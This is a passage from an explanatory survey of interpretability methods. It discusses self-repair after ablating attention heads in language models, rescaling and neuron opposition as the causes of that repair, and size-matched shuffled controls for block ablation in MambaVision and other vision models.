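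These figures provide little evidence about pathways in which every neuron stays in range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in which a neuron left its range, but at most 2.6% of those in which none did. Liu and Chen add that clamping can make later components compensate, which would distort the estimate.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers are an early example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated head. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate, even in models trained without dropout, so this kind of redundancy doesn't require training with parts missing.

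Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

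Researchers have found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

One cause is the rescaling before the final logits, in which the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head's output often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows:

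change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop, without any later component responding.

The size of this contribution depends on the replacement. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in the last layer could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed during the ablation.

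They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this number as rough. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, which can distort the average when the data are this noisy.

Another cause is that some later neurons normally cancel part of what a head contributes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for the removal of one head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. This neuron varied from prompt to prompt.

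Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition explains self-repair more generally. They used their scale from +1 (the current prompt's value) to −1 (its partner's) to change the one or two neurons that carried most of a true-or-false verdict. If backup components switched on only after a loss, their contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, it changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × position on the scale

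Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, meaning they opposed the signal and did so less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the halfway points fairly well, but other smooth curves might have done so too. On IOI, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the pattern, and all seven had negative slopes.

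If later layers respond linearly, the amount of compensation must depend on the replacement value. Counterfactual ablation moves a neuron from +1 to −1, which reduces the later layers' opposition by twice as much as moving it to the midpoint, 0. The fraction of the loss that later layers offset could still be the same, because the neuron's own contribution also changes by twice as much. Zero ablation can put the neuron anywhere on this scale, so its effect on compensation varies from prompt to prompt.

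In this experiment, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The figures don't directly conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues shifted one or two neurons towards a partner's value, while Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of whole heads and used a different denominator.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component has a small role. It may still accurately measure how well the model could do without the component, which is Li and Janson's question, since backup is part of what the model can do. Rushing and Nanda think that partial self-repair rarely hides the most important parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but it could affect whether borderline components are judged important.

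### Comparing an ablation with a disturbance of the same size

A large effect can also mislead, because some places in a network are fragile. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ask how much damage another disturbance of the same size would do at the same place. They study image classifiers, mainly MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba layers.

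Mean ablation changes the residual stream by a vector equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. Kousar and Zia's control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled. It might replace (3, −1, 0, 2) with (0, 2, 3, −1), for example, which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. An observer who knew the shuffle could recover nearly all of the block's original output, so missing information can explain very little of the damage the control causes.

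On 50,000 images, ablating one block of the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost the same amount. The mean difference across blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The comparison can detect a difference, as it did in two models that use only attention. Ablating a single block lowered accuracy by as much as 4.2 points more than its control did in DeiT-Small, and by as much as 1.0 point more in Swin-T.

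The match in MambaVision is close partly because there was little damage to explain. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical difference between ablation and control by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision looks similar to Swin-T.

The shuffled control has its own weakness, since it can put large values in channels where values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it reduced performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. In MambaVision, a second control that only flipped the signs of some entries gave similar results, so misplaced large values are unlikely to explain the shuffled control's effect there.

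The size of the disturbance also matters when comparing replacement methods. Resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the model's 12 blocks. Kousar and Zia point out that two random outputs typically differ by √2 times as much as one output differs from the mean, so resampling disturbs the stream more. Evidence for the wrong image would also increase the damage, and testing a shuffled version of the resampling disturbance would help separate the two explanations.

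Removing all six attention blocks together from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its performance by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled disturbances of the same sizes, with the same alignment to one another, lowered it by only 7.8 points. For the six Mamba blocks, removal lowered performance by 3.9 points and the shuffled disturbances by 1.8. The blocks therefore carry information that the model needs, but when only one is missing, the others compensate for most of the loss.
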